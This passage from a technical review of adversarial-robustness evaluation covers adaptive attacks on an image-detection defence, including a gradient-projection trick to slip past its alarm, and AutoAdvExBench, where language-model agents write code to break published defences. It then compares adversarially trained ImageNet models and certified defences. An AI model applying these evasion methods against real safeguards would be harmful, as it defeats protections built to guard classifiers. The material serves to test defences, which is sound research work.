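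The weight β belongs to the attack and the defence is the same in all four columns, so the rise to 34.7% is not evidence in BaP's favour. The tester should try many weights and count an image as broken if any of them succeeds, which would give a figure of 27.2% or lower. The most effective single weight for the attack could also lie between the values tested, which are a factor of ten apart. Choosing the constant c in the Carlini–Wagner attack poses the same problem.

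An attacker can also avoid the weight altogether. Let g be the gradient of the cross-entropy loss and a the gradient of the alarm response. Subtracting from g the part that lies along a gives

$$g'=g-\frac{g\cdot a}{\|a\|_2^2}\,a$$

A small step along g′ still raises the loss but leaves the alarm response almost unchanged. The attacker can use g′ when the response is near the threshold and the ordinary gradient when the response is well below it.

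There are other reasons to think 27.2% is too high. The adaptive loss ignores the three correction steps, even though BaP can change a suspicious image by four times the attacker's budget. The correction uses only the signs of gradients, so ordinary backpropagation through it wouldn't help much. The attacker could simply use BPDA instead, computing BaP's correction at each step, holding it fixed, and taking the classifier's gradient at the corrected image. Ten steps are also very few for a search with two goals.

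The results at larger budgets also give reason for doubt. Wang and colleagues ran seven attacks with different goals at 4/255, using 50 steps, and BaP kept a robust accuracy between 34.6% and 42.4%. If the tests used the same images, the true robust accuracy at 4/255 is at most 27.2%, so all seven attacks missed adversarial examples that the adaptive attack had found with a quarter of the budget. This is probably because larger changes set off the alarm more strongly, and none of the seven attacks tried to avoid triggering it. Three of the seven are called AutoAttack, but they use only one of its components, targeted APGD, so they aren't the standard test.

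R-TPT's score of 51.0% is even less reliable, because the attack used to measure it does not account for how R-TPT works. Comparing 51.0% with 27.2% therefore does not show which defence is more robust.

### Leaving the attack to language models

Adapting an attack to each new defence takes expert time, which is one reason so many weak evaluations get published. AutoAdvExBench (2025) is a benchmark in which language-model agents try to break defences by writing and running their own attack code. A group of agents broke 37% of its real-world defences and 87% of its simplified ones. The gap suggests that the agents often knew the right kind of attack but struggled to apply it to real research code. These results are the clearest evidence against the view, held by Tramèr and colleagues in 2020, that adapting attacks could not be automated.

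*Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, a public collection of the agents' logs, covers OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, and a combination of Sonnet 3.5 with OpenAI's o3. The newest of these models date from early 2025. Language models have become far better at programming since, so current agents could probably achieve well above the 37%.

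An agent's successful attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the altered images through the defence and measure how much the images were changed. For randomised defences, this check needs new random draws. An agent's failure is much weaker evidence, since the agent may have used the wrong gradient or the wrong β, as human testers have. Designers could still run such agents on their own defences before publication, when a successful attack harms them least.

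## Comparing adversarially trained models across budgets

Most of the defences covered so far lost nearly all their measured robustness when attacked properly, whereas adversarially trained models usually lose only a few points. Comparing these models is difficult for other reasons. The best model can change with the norm or the budget, and a three-point gap between two models may come from the attack or the choice of test images.

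### Why a better attack costs these models so little

Adversarial training puts one search inside another. For each training image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, an attack looks for the change that raises the loss ℓ most. The training step then adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the loss on the altered image:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\bigl(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\bigr)$$

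The inner attack has to be short because it runs every time training uses an image. Singh and colleagues used two steps of APGD. According to *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), Salman and colleagues trained a set of ImageNet networks in 2020 on L2 adversarial examples made with three steps of PGD and a step size of ⅔ε. Three steps of that size add up to 2ε, enough to cross the allowed ball.

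An adversarially trained model is usually an ordinary network, with no rounding, noise or purifier between the attacker and the gradient, so PGD works on it without adaptation. The model has also been trained against nearly the same attack that the tester runs, so a stronger attack mainly adds errors that the short training attack tends to miss. Some variants of adversarial training, such as Feature Scatter, are exceptions because they mask the model's gradients.

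*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) reports a re-test of 49 models with AutoAttack, which lowered all but one of the published robust accuracy scores. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 of the models and more than 30 points for eight. On CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model fell from 47.0% to 44.0%, while another model fell from 68.7% to 36.5%. The second model was almost 22 points better than the first on the published figures but almost 8 points worse under AutoAttack.

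Under AutoAttack, the robust accuracy of all six models trained for L2 robustness stayed fairly close to the reported figures. Five CIFAR-10 models lost between 0.1 and 3.9 points at ε = 0.5. The sixth, an ImageNet model that Engstrom and colleagues released in 2019, lost 6.8 points at ε = 3, from a reported 35.1% to 28.3%. The AutoAttack figure comes from 1,000 images and the reported one may not, so the choice of images could explain part of that drop.

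### Scoring an attack over the whole curve

A robustness curve shows how robust accuracy falls as the budget grows. Attacks are hard to compare at a single budget, because one may be better at finding very small changes and another at succeeding on the most resistant images. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks by the area under their robustness curves. It capped the number of passes through the model and kept the best adversarial example from each run. The cap and the shared setup matter because earlier papers had compared attacks that used different amounts of computation, and implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results.

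The area is the average length of the shortest successful change to each image, counting zero for images that the model already gets wrong. If that change has length d, the image counts as robust at every budget below d and adds d/N to the area, where N is the number of images. A stronger attack finds shorter changes and so gives a smaller area.

Cinà and colleagues take the shortest change that any of their attacks found for each image as the reference. Let $A_a$ be the area for attack a, $A_{\text{best}}$ the area for the reference, ρ(0) the clean accuracy, and $\varepsilon_0$ the budget at which the reference breaks every image. The score is

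$$\text{score}(a)=\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-A_{\text{best}}}$$

An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 1, and one that breaks nothing within $\varepsilon_0$ scores 0.

Suppose the reference lengths for five correctly classified images are 0.4, 0.9, 1.7, 2.6 and 4.1, with an average of 1.94. A slightly weaker attack finds 0.5, 0.9, 1.9, 3.1 and 4.1, with an average of 2.10. Its score is (4.1 − 2.10)/(4.1 − 1.94), or 93%. At ε = 2, both attacks leave 40% of the images unbroken, but at ε = 3, the reference leaves 20% and the weaker attack leaves 40%. An attack can therefore score above 90% and still differ greatly from the reference at a particular budget, so a tester checking a claim at ε = 3 still needs the robust accuracy at that budget.

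### A stronger set of L2 attacks

Scionis and colleagues used this score to choose sets of attacks in the most thorough L2 comparison of adversarially trained ImageNet models so far. Of their 20 CIFAR-10 and ten ImageNet models, they used 17 to choose the attacks and the other 13 for testing. They selected attacks greedily and could run each one normally, from five random starting points, or aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes.

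The set was saved at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. The largest L2 set uses about half its passes for PDGD and divides the rest almost equally between ALMA and APGD_min. Most of the increase from 4,000 to 12,000 passes came from restarts and targeted runs.

The table shows their results, in per cent, for the ten ImageNet models on 1,000 validation images. "ResNet" includes wider versions of that older convolutional design, and "newer" covers transformers and ConvNeXt.

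| Model | Design | L∞ 4/255, AutoAttack | L2 ε = 3, AutoAttack | L2 ε = 3, 12,000-pass set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3 | newer | 53.9 | 20.3 | 15.5 |
| I9 | newer | 53.8 | 31.6 | 27.4 |
| I10 | newer | 53.0 | 31.4 | 27.5 |
| I4 | newer | 51.3 | 34.3 | 31.3 |
| I2 | newer | 46.0 | 27.5 | 25.6 |
| I1 | ResNet | 45.2 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| I8 | ResNet | 39.1 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| I6 | ResNet | 32.2 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
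| I7 | ResNet | 29.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| I5 | ResNet | 27.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

The new set of attacks lowered the L2 figure for every model, by 0.4 to 4.8 points. The two largest drops were on I3 and I9, which weren't used to choose the attacks, so the set wasn't tuned to them.

Extra computation doesn't fully explain the improvement. Even the 4,000-pass set reduced I3 to 16.8% and I9 to 28.9%. AutoAttack averaged fewer than 4,000 passes on both models, but it uses up to about 9,700 on an image that survives, and the 4,000-pass set broke dozens of those images with less than half as many.

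For L∞ budgets, the 12,000-pass set gained almost nothing over AutoAttack, which did at least as well on nine of the ten ImageNet models. For L2 attacks on the four CIFAR-10 models trained only on L2 examples, the two methods never differed by more than 0.1 points. AutoAttack's figures thus seem tightest when the test uses the same norm as the training, and looser when an L∞-trained model faces an L2 attack. If this pattern also holds on ImageNet, the 28.3% for Engstrom and colleagues' L2-trained model may be quite close to the true value. Scionis and colleagues didn't include any L2-trained ImageNet model, so nobody can check this from their results.

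Scionis and colleagues list I3 as adversarially trained, but it comes from research on input gradients, and its designers probably trained it by penalising large gradients on unaltered images. If so, the largest drop for an adversarially trained model is I9's 4.2 points.

All the attacks in the set follow gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't faithfully test defences that mask gradients or contain non-differentiable steps. This risk is small for ordinary adversarial training but larger for unusual defences, so it makes sense to run Square Attack too. Combining the new set's results with AutoAttack's for each image might also give lower figures than either column in the table.

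### Robust in one norm, fragile in another

Under AutoAttack, I7 has 29.5% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 4/255 but only 1.4% at an L2 budget of 3. I1 and I2 differ by less than one percentage point in the L∞ test and by 21 points in the L2 test. L∞ training does not include the larger changes to individual pixel values that an L2 budget allows.

Under AutoAttack at ε = 3, the five ResNets score 6.5% or less, and the five newer networks score at least 20.3%. The newer networks were also trained differently, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from architecture.

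Singh and colleagues separated some of these causes by adding changes to the training one at a time. The table shows results for their two L∞-trained versions of ConvNeXt-T, one with a patch-based first layer and the other with a first layer of ordinary convolutions. The figures are percentage accuracy under AutoAttack, for budgets of 4/255 (L∞) and 2 (L2).

| Training | Patches: clean | Patches: L∞ | Patches: L2 | Convolutions: clean | Convolutions: L∞ | Convolutions: L2 |
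|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From random weights | 64.0 | 37.1 | 28.9 | 64.2 | 37.6 | 40.2 |
| Starting from a trained ordinary network | 69.4 | 41.6 | 42.4 | 69.1 | 42.2 | 42.4 |
| Plus heavy image augmentation | 71.0 | 46.5 | 38.1 | 69.1 | 47.5 | 47.8 |
| Plus 300 training epochs instead of 50 | 72.4 | 48.6 | 38.0 | 72.7 | 49.5 | 48.4 |

Starting from a network already trained normally on ImageNet raised the patch version's L2 accuracy by 13.5 points but its L∞ accuracy by only 4.5, and closed the L2 gap between the two versions. Heavy augmentation, which mixes, crops and recolours the training images, then reopened the gap. It raised the patch version's L∞ accuracy by 4.9 points but lowered its L2 accuracy by 4.3.

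A designer who kept the patch version with the best L∞ score would therefore get 38.0% in the L2 test and discard a model with 42.4%. Singh and colleagues' results also offer a way to avoid this trade-off, at least for this network, which is to start it with ordinary convolutions. With those in place, no change to the training reduced L2 accuracy.

### Training on L2 examples directly

The obvious way to get L2 robustness is to train on L2 adversarial examples. Engstrom and colleagues released one ImageNet model trained this way and another, I6, trained on L∞ examples. Under AutoAttack at ε = 3, the L2-trained model scores 28.3% and I6 scores 4.3%. Each figure comes from 1,000 images, probably not the same 1,000, but the 24-point gap is far too large to come from the choice of images. The L2-trained model had lower clean accuracy, though, at 55.3% compared with 63.4% for I6 on AutoAttack's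 sample.

Newer networks can reach similar L2 robustness without L2 training. I4, one of Singh and colleagues' models, scores 34.3% in the same kind of test, although it trained only on L∞ examples. I4 also has a more modern design and a much better training recipe, so its score doesn't show that L∞ training is better for L2 robustness. A more informative test would compare two copies of a modern network, one trained on each norm, using the same images and attacks, but neither Singh and colleagues nor Scionis and colleagues ran one.

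Salman and colleagues' L2-trained networks could fill part of the gap. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* uses seven L2-robust networks, including ResNets, a DenseNet and a VGG, all trained with Salman and colleagues' settings of 90 passes through the data and a tenfold cut in the learning rate every 30 passes. The two Salman models in Scionis and colleagues' table, I7 and I8, are L∞-trained and keep only 1.0% and 1.6% at ε = 3. Running the same attack set on L2-trained networks of similar design would show how much of that weakness comes from the training norm.

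### The best published L2 results

RobustBench, the usual place to look up robust models, has no L2 ranking for ImageNet. As of May 2026, it ranked ImageNet models by L∞ robustness at 4/255 and by accuracy on images with common corruptions such as fog and blur. Its only L2 ranking was for CIFAR-10, at ε = 0.5. Researchers who take models from RobustBench therefore tend to choose them by L∞ score. Reznik and colleagues did so in 2026, when they added 17 models from the top of the L∞ ranking to the four they had trained on or studied in detail.

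The *RobustBench* list has an advantage for comparisons because its rules exclude most of the defences on which AutoAttack does badly. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues accept only models that have useful gradients, give the same answer every time and don't run an optimisation on each image. They argue that a standard attack is usually accurate enough for such models without an adaptive one, but they still accept attacks submitted by others that lower a model's score.

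The highest published L2 score on ImageNet appears to be 70.4% at ε = 2, from Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. Their largest model, which has about a billion parameters, reached this score without any L2 training. They first trained it on small images with a one- or two-step attack, using 5.12 billion samples from a web collection of captioned pictures, and then briefly on larger images with a three-step attack. It scores 83.9% on clean images and 71.0% at an L∞ budget of 4/255.

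Image size complicates the comparison with earlier models. Wang and colleagues also list one of Singh and colleagues' models at two sizes:

| Model and image size | Average change allowed at ε = 2 | L∞ 4/255 | L2 ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L, 224 × 224 | 1.31/255 | 57.7% | 47.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L, 320 × 320 | 0.92/255 | 59.4% | 56.2% |
| Wang and colleagues' largest, 336 × 336 | 0.88/255 | 71.0% | 70.4% |

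Both ConvNeXt-L rows use the same weights. Enlarging the images raised the network's L∞ accuracy by 1.7 points and its L2 accuracy by 9.2. A fixed L2 budget allows less change per pixel value on a larger image, so most of the 9.2 points probably come from a weaker attack.

Wang and colleagues' model finished its training at 336 × 336, and they presumably tested it at that size. An L2 budget of 2 would then allow the same average change per pixel as a budget of 1.33 on a 224 × 224 image. The model leads the 320-pixel result, the fairest available comparison, by about 14 points. It is very likely the most L2-robust of the three, but its 70.4% needs a note about image size if it is listed in the same column as the 224-pixel scores.

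### When curves cross

Two robustness curves must cross if one model does better on clean images and the other does better at some larger budget. Singh and colleagues' results contain an example. After the full training recipe, the patch version of ConvNeXt-T scores 72.4% on clean images and 38.0% at ε = 2. The version without heavy augmentation or the longer training scores 69.4% and 42.4%. Which model is more robust therefore depends on the budget. The second overtakes the first somewhere between 0 and 2, and would do so at about ε = 0.8 if both curves were straight lines.

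Scionis and colleagues measured how common such changes are by ranking their models under AutoAttack at ten budgets. In L2 tests on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places. In L∞ tests on ImageNet, all ten models moved at least two places.

These counts make rankings look somewhat less stable than they are at useful budgets. Close to ε = 0, the models rank by clean accuracy. At very large budgets, nearly every model has failed on nearly every image, so a few images can decide the order. Even at ε = 3, I9 classifies two more images out of 1,000 correctly than I10 under AutoAttack, and one fewer under the 12,000-pass set, so neither result is a good reason to prefer one model. The useful crossings are at budgets where the models still classify many images correctly and the gap between them is clear on either side of the crossing.

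To rank models without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues compare the areas under the models' curves. For each image, they find which model in the group takes the longest change to fool. These longest distances define an imaginary best model, and each real model's score is its area divided by the imaginary model's area. Suppose fooling model A on three images takes changes of length 1, 4 and 4, and fooling model B takes changes of length 3, 2 and 1. The imaginary model's lengths are then 3, 4 and 4. The totals are 9 for A, 6 for B and 11 for the imaginary model, so A scores 9/11, or 82%, and B scores 6/11, or 55%.

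The scores depend on which other models are in the group. Without B, A would score 100%. But all the scores have the same denominator, so adding a model can't change the order of the others.

On ImageNet with L2 attacks, the area scores run from 24.1% for I7 to 86.3% for I4, and the order is almost the same as at ε = 3. The area scores separate the weak models much more clearly. I1 and I7 are less than four points apart at ε = 3 but 17 points apart by area, because both have mostly failed by ε = 3 but I1 withstands considerably larger changes on average.

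The area under the curve can favour the wrong model for a claim about small budgets, because it also rewards resistance to large changes. Suppose an attacker needs a change of length 2.5 to fool model C on any image, while model D can be fooled by a change of 0.5 on half the images and 6 on the other half. D scores better because its average is larger, at 3.25. But at ε = 2, C gets every image right and D gets half of them wrong. If the claim only covers budgets up to ε = 3, the tester can count every length above 3 as 3, which gives C an average of 2.5 and D an average of 1.75. Plotting the curves would also show C's advantage at ε = 2. Scionis and colleagues advise users to consider which part of the curve matters to them.

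Attack strength has to be equal in a comparison, or at least known. Scionis and colleagues suggest testing a new model with the 4,000-pass set first, and rejecting it if its curve lies entirely below that of an established model tested with 12,000 passes. More passes can only lower the new model's curve, so they can't reverse the order of the two measured curves. This is a sensible way to screen models, and it saves two-thirds of the computation. It doesn't prove that the new model is less robust, because both curves are upper bounds, and an untried attack might lower the established model's curve much further.

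### How many images a comparison needs

A score on a sample of images also differs by chance from the score on all the images the sample represents. For a robust accuracy R measured on N randomly chosen images, the usual 95% margin is

$$\pm\,1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{R\,(1-R)}{N}}$$

At R = 50%, the margin is about ±3.1 points for 1,000 images and ±1.4 for 5,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. If a claim covers only a listed set of images and the tester attacks all of them, there is no sampling error, but the result may not hold for other images.

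Published scores for Engstrom and colleagues' L∞-trained model vary between sets of test images. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, it scored 27.6% on the 1,000 images in the 2020 tests, 29.2% on RobustBench's 5,000 and 32.2% on Scionis and colleagues' 1,000, a range of 4.6 points. Two separate random samples of 1,000 would differ by more than 4 points only about one time in 20, so small differences in how the teams prepared the images may have contributed. I1 and I5 also appear on RobustBench, and they scored 4.6 and 1.5 points higher, respectively, on Scionis and colleagues' sample. That sample was probably a little easier than average, which would raise all ten models' scores but affect the comparison between them less.

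The margin is much smaller for the difference between two attacks on the same images. Most images don't affect the difference at all, because both attacks break them or both fail. Let b be the number that only the first attack breaks and c the number that only the second breaks. The difference in robust accuracy is (b − c)/N, and its 95% margin is approximately

$$\pm\,\frac{1.96}{N}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}\,}$$

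On I9 at ε = 3, AutoAttack left 316 of 1,000 images unbroken and the 12,000-pass set left 274. If these scores came from two independent samples, the difference would be 4.2 points with a margin of ±4.0, so it would barely exceed the margin. But both attacks used the same 1,000 images. If the new set broke everything AutoAttack broke and 42 more, then b = 42 and c = 0, and the margin is only ±1.2. If it instead broke 60 images that AutoAttack missed and missed 18 that AutoAttack broke, the difference would still be 4.2 points, with a margin of ±1.7. Calculating this margin requires the results for each image, which is a good reason to publish them along with the totals.

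For the images tested, the tester can take the lower figure without needing a margin to choose between the attacks. The margin shows whether the stronger attack would probably keep its advantage on new images.

The same formula works for comparing two models on the same images. In May 2026, the top two ImageNet models on RobustBench had L∞ scores of 59.68% and 59.56%, a difference of six images out of 5,000. If the two models' results differed on 300 images, the lead would have to be about 34 images to exceed the 95% margin, so the models are effectively tied.

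## Proving how much robustness a model has at least

Even after the strongest attack, a model's true robust accuracy may lie anywhere between zero and the measured figure. A lower bound is provided by a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation shorter than a stated length, the certified radius, can change the model's answer on a given image. Certified accuracy at ε is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε.

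Exact proofs are feasible only for fairly small networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that no exact method had yet worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, and ImageNet networks have millions. The paper's own method, randomised smoothing, avoids this problem by building a new classifier from the network and proving how robust that classifier is instead.

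### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing makes many noisy copies of the image, runs an ordinary network on each and returns the class with the most votes. Every pixel value in a copy gets its own random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If f is the network, called the base classifier, and ξ is the noise, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr_{\xi}\bigl[f(x+\xi)=c\bigr],\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

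Suppose the winning class has probability p, and p is above one half. Cohen and colleagues prove that g gives the same answer for every change with an L2 length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard normal distribution is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the radius is 0.64. The noise on a 224 × 224 image has a typical L2 length of 194, about 300 times the radius.

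The proof asks what happens when an attacker shifts the image by δ. The cloud of noisy copies shifts too, and the network may do worse on the new cloud than on the old one. The worst possible network with p = 0.9 puts its 10% of errors where the shift adds the most probability, which is on the far side of the cloud in the direction of δ. Its decision boundary is then a flat surface at right angles to δ, 0.64 away from the image. After a shift of length d, this network is still right with probability

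$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

That is 61% for d = 0.5, 50% for d = 0.64 and 45% for d = 0.7. No other network with p = 0.9 can do worse, so the right class keeps its majority for any change shorter than 0.64. The argument depends only on p, so it works for networks of any size.

L2 is the natural norm here because this noise is the same in every direction, so only the length of δ matters. Cohen and colleagues also prove that p alone can't support a stronger guarantee, since for any longer change, some network with the same p would have its vote flipped. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes converted L2 certificates as state of the art even for L∞ budgets. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, however, a certified L2 radius of 3 proves robustness only to an L∞ budget of 2/255, and the usual 4/255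 would need a radius of 6.1.

Larger images can have larger certified radii. Doubling an image's height and width lets the defender double σ, because averaging each 2 × 2 block brings the noise back down to its original level. The certified radius also doubles, but the average change it allows per pixel value stays the same.

### What a finite sample can prove

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the tester estimates it:

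1. Classify 100 noisy copies and pick the most common class.
2. Classify a fresh set of n copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower bound on p that is wrong with probability at most α, usually 0.1%.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius that follows from the bound. Otherwise, abstain.

The second set has to be fresh because a sample used to pick the best-performing class probably overstates that class's performance a little.

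If 90% of the copies vote for the class at σ = 0.5, the provable radius is about 0.38 with 100 copies, 0.61 with 10,000 and 0.63 with 100,000. More copies soon stop helping in this case, but they matter much more when p is close to 1. Even if all n copies agree, the bound on p is only $\alpha^{1/n}$, which limits the radius to

$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right)$$

| Noise level σ | Largest radius, 10,000 copies | Largest radius, 100,000 copies |
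|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.91 |
| 1 | 3.20 | 3.81 |

These limits show that a much-cited result contains a misprint. The summary table of Cohen and colleagues lists 19% certified accuracy at radius 2 for σ = 0.5, along with 57% clean accuracy. But at σ = 0.5, their 100,000 noisy copies can't certify a radius above 1.91. Their full results list the 19% under σ = 1, where clean accuracy is 44%.

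A radius close to the limit leaves almost no room for wrong votes. To certify a radius of 3 at σ = 1, the tester needs to show that p is at least 99.87%. With 10,000 copies, that allows at most three wrong votes. Using 100,000 copies allows about 100, which is roughly three times the error rate allowed with 10,000.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues trained their ResNet-50 on noisy photographs, because a network trained only on clean ones can't be relied on to recognise objects through this much noise. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) added adversarial training and raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 12% to 20% at radius 3, again on 500 images.

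Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, trained nothing at all. They used a published diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before passing it to BEiT, a published classifier with 88.6% accuracy on clean images. The diffusion model expects an image multiplied by √α_t plus noise of variance 1 − α_t, where α_t depends on the step t of its schedule. They therefore choose the step at which

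$$\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}=\sigma^2$$

and multiply the noisy copy by √α_t. The model works with pixel values from −1 to 1, so a σ of 0.5 on the 0–1 scale becomes 1, and α_t is 0.5. Certified radii need the opposite correction, and Carlini and colleagues halve them to get back to the 0–1 scale.

The diffusion model runs for one step only. DiffPure, the purification defence without a proof, removes noise in many steps, which gives sharper pictures. But some of the extra detail is invented, and the classifier recognised the blurry one-step versions more often. On CIFAR-10, a many-step method that adds no new noise along the way did better than a single step, but it needed 35 runs of the diffusion model per copy.

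*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) varies the noise level between images. One smoothed model selects σ = 0.5 or σ = 1 for each image, and a second classifies the image using that noise level. The certified radius is the smaller of the two models' radii, because the classifier's guarantee holds only if the selected σ stays the same.

The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets. The first two rows use σ = 0.25 at radius 0.5, σ = 0.5 at radius 1, and σ = 1 at radii 2 and 3.

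| Method | Copies | Test images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 100,000 | 500 | 49 (67) | 37 (57) | 19 (44) | 12 (44) |
| Carlini and colleagues | 10,000 | 1,000 | 71.1 (82.8) | 54.3 (77.1) | 29.5 (60.0) | 13.1 (60.0) |
| Sun and colleagues | 10,000 | probably 500 | 60.6 (74.0) | 48.0 (74.0) | 17.0 (74.0) | not given |

The first two rows switch to a different model as the radius grows, so neither is a robustness curve for a single model. Carlini and colleagues' 29.5% at radius 2 comes from their σ = 1 model, which certifies only 50.0% at radius 0.5, not 71.1%. Someone who has to deploy a single model therefore can't get both 71.1% and 29.5%. Sun and colleagues' row describes one system. They don't give the number of ImageNet images alongside these results, but every score is a multiple of 0.2%, which fits a sample of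 500.

Denoising helps most at small radii. In Carlini and colleagues' own comparison, DRT, an earlier method for training ensembles of models, scores 39.8% at radius 1.5 and 30.4% at radius 2, against their 38.1% and 29.5%. This doesn't quite support their claim to beat every earlier certified defence up to a radius of 2. Those gaps are too small to matter with 1,000 images, but at radius 3 DRT leads clearly, by 23.4% to 13.1%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model, given very heavy noise, fills in features of the wrong class. Their smaller number of copies may also have contributed, since it allows only three wrong votes at that radius.

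Sun and colleagues report relative gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% over an earlier variable-noise method at radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5, or 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. In the same experiments, Carlini and colleagues' method with σ fixed at 0.5 did better than Sun and colleagues' variable-noise system at all three radii, with 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%. The variable-noise system does better only beyond radius 1.6, where the fixed-noise method can't prove any robustness. Varying the noise therefore seems useful for a defender who needs some protection at radius 2, but it doesn't set a record at any radius.

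The fixed-noise scores are also about 2 to 6 points lower than those Carlini and colleagues published for the same method and noise levels. Small samples probably explain much of the gap, since a score near 50% on 500 images has a margin of error of about ±4.4 points.

The 2022 results at radii 0.5 and 1 may no longer be the best. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports a new state of the art for this kind of defence, achieved by training on the denoiser's most harmful errors.

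### Limiting how fast the outputs can change

A second kind of certificate uses the model's Lipschitz constant and needs no noise or sampling. A function has a Lipschitz constant of K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. The linear classifier s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.5 has K = 5. Its score at (0.5, 0.5) is 1, so the certified radius there is 1/5 = 0.2, which is exactly the distance to the nearest error.

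For a network with many classes, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) bases the certificate on the margin m, the gap between the two highest class scores. If K limits the L2 change in the whole list of scores, the gap between any two of them changes by at most √2 K per unit of distance, and the certified radius is

$$R=\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,K}$$

With K = 1, a margin of 0.2 gives a radius of 0.14, and a radius of 1 needs a margin of 1.41.

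Randomised smoothing works by the same principle. Cohen and colleagues note that Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, whatever the base classifier. At σ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(p) can therefore fall by at most 2 per unit of distance. It starts at 1.28 when p = 0.9 and has to reach zero before the class loses its majority, so the certified radius is again 0.64.

A good K is hard to find for a deep network. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid bound, but often a very loose one. If each of 32 layers can stretch a change by a factor of 1.1, the product is 21. The actual network may stretch changes far less, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most, and the certified radius would then be many times too small.

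Designers therefore build networks in which the bound is tight from the start. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Between these matrices, the network shifts some features to neighbouring positions in the image and takes the absolute value of others. None of these steps can enlarge a change to its input, so K is 1 for the whole network. The paper includes a proof that, if the image wraps around at its edges, the only single-channel convolutions that preserve every distance are such shifts, with or without a change of sign, which is why the network has no ordinary convolutions.

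The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets, for this network and two earlier ones.

| Model | Parameters | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 35.0 (45.6) | 14.2 (18.8) |
| BRONet, with generated training images | 86 million | 40.7 (52.3) | not given |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.2 (57.0) | 22.4 (41.0) |

Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each radius. They report a 3-point lead at 36/255, but over networks trained without generated images. BRONet trained with such images is only half a point behind LipNeXt and about a twentieth of its size. LipNeXt's gain at radius 1 is more substantial and may continue with wider networks. On a 400-class version of ImageNet, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at that radius from 22.9% to 30.0%.

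A radius of 36/255, or 0.14, is tiny for an ImageNet photograph. DDN needed changes averaging 0.36 to fool an undefended Inception v3, so an ordinary network probably resists changes of 0.14 on many images, though nobody has proved this. At radius 1, where the two kinds of certificate can be compared, smoothing with a diffusion model certifies 54.3% of images and LipNeXt certifies 22.4%. Some of the difference comes from BEiT's extra training data.

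### Reading a proof beside an attack

For one model, one set of images and one budget,

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}$$

Suppose a certificate covers 380 of 1,000 images at ε = 1 and an attack at the same budget breaks 480. The true robust accuracy is then between 38% and 52%, and the other 140 images are neither certified nor broken. The comparison also checks the tester's code. An attack should never break a certified image, so if it does, there is almost certainly a mistake in the attack, the certificate or the units.

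The gap can be wide even for a single model. Cohen and colleagues attacked their smoothed ImageNet classifier at σ = 0.25 with 20 steps of PGD, averaging the gradient over 1,000 noise draws at each step. On images with a certified radius R, the attack succeeded 17% of the time within 1.5R and 53% of the time within 2R. For about half the images, the certified radius was therefore at least half the true radius. For the rest, either the model was much more robust than certified or the attack was too weak. A weak attack is quite plausible, because PGD raised the average loss, which doesn't necessarily change the majority vote.

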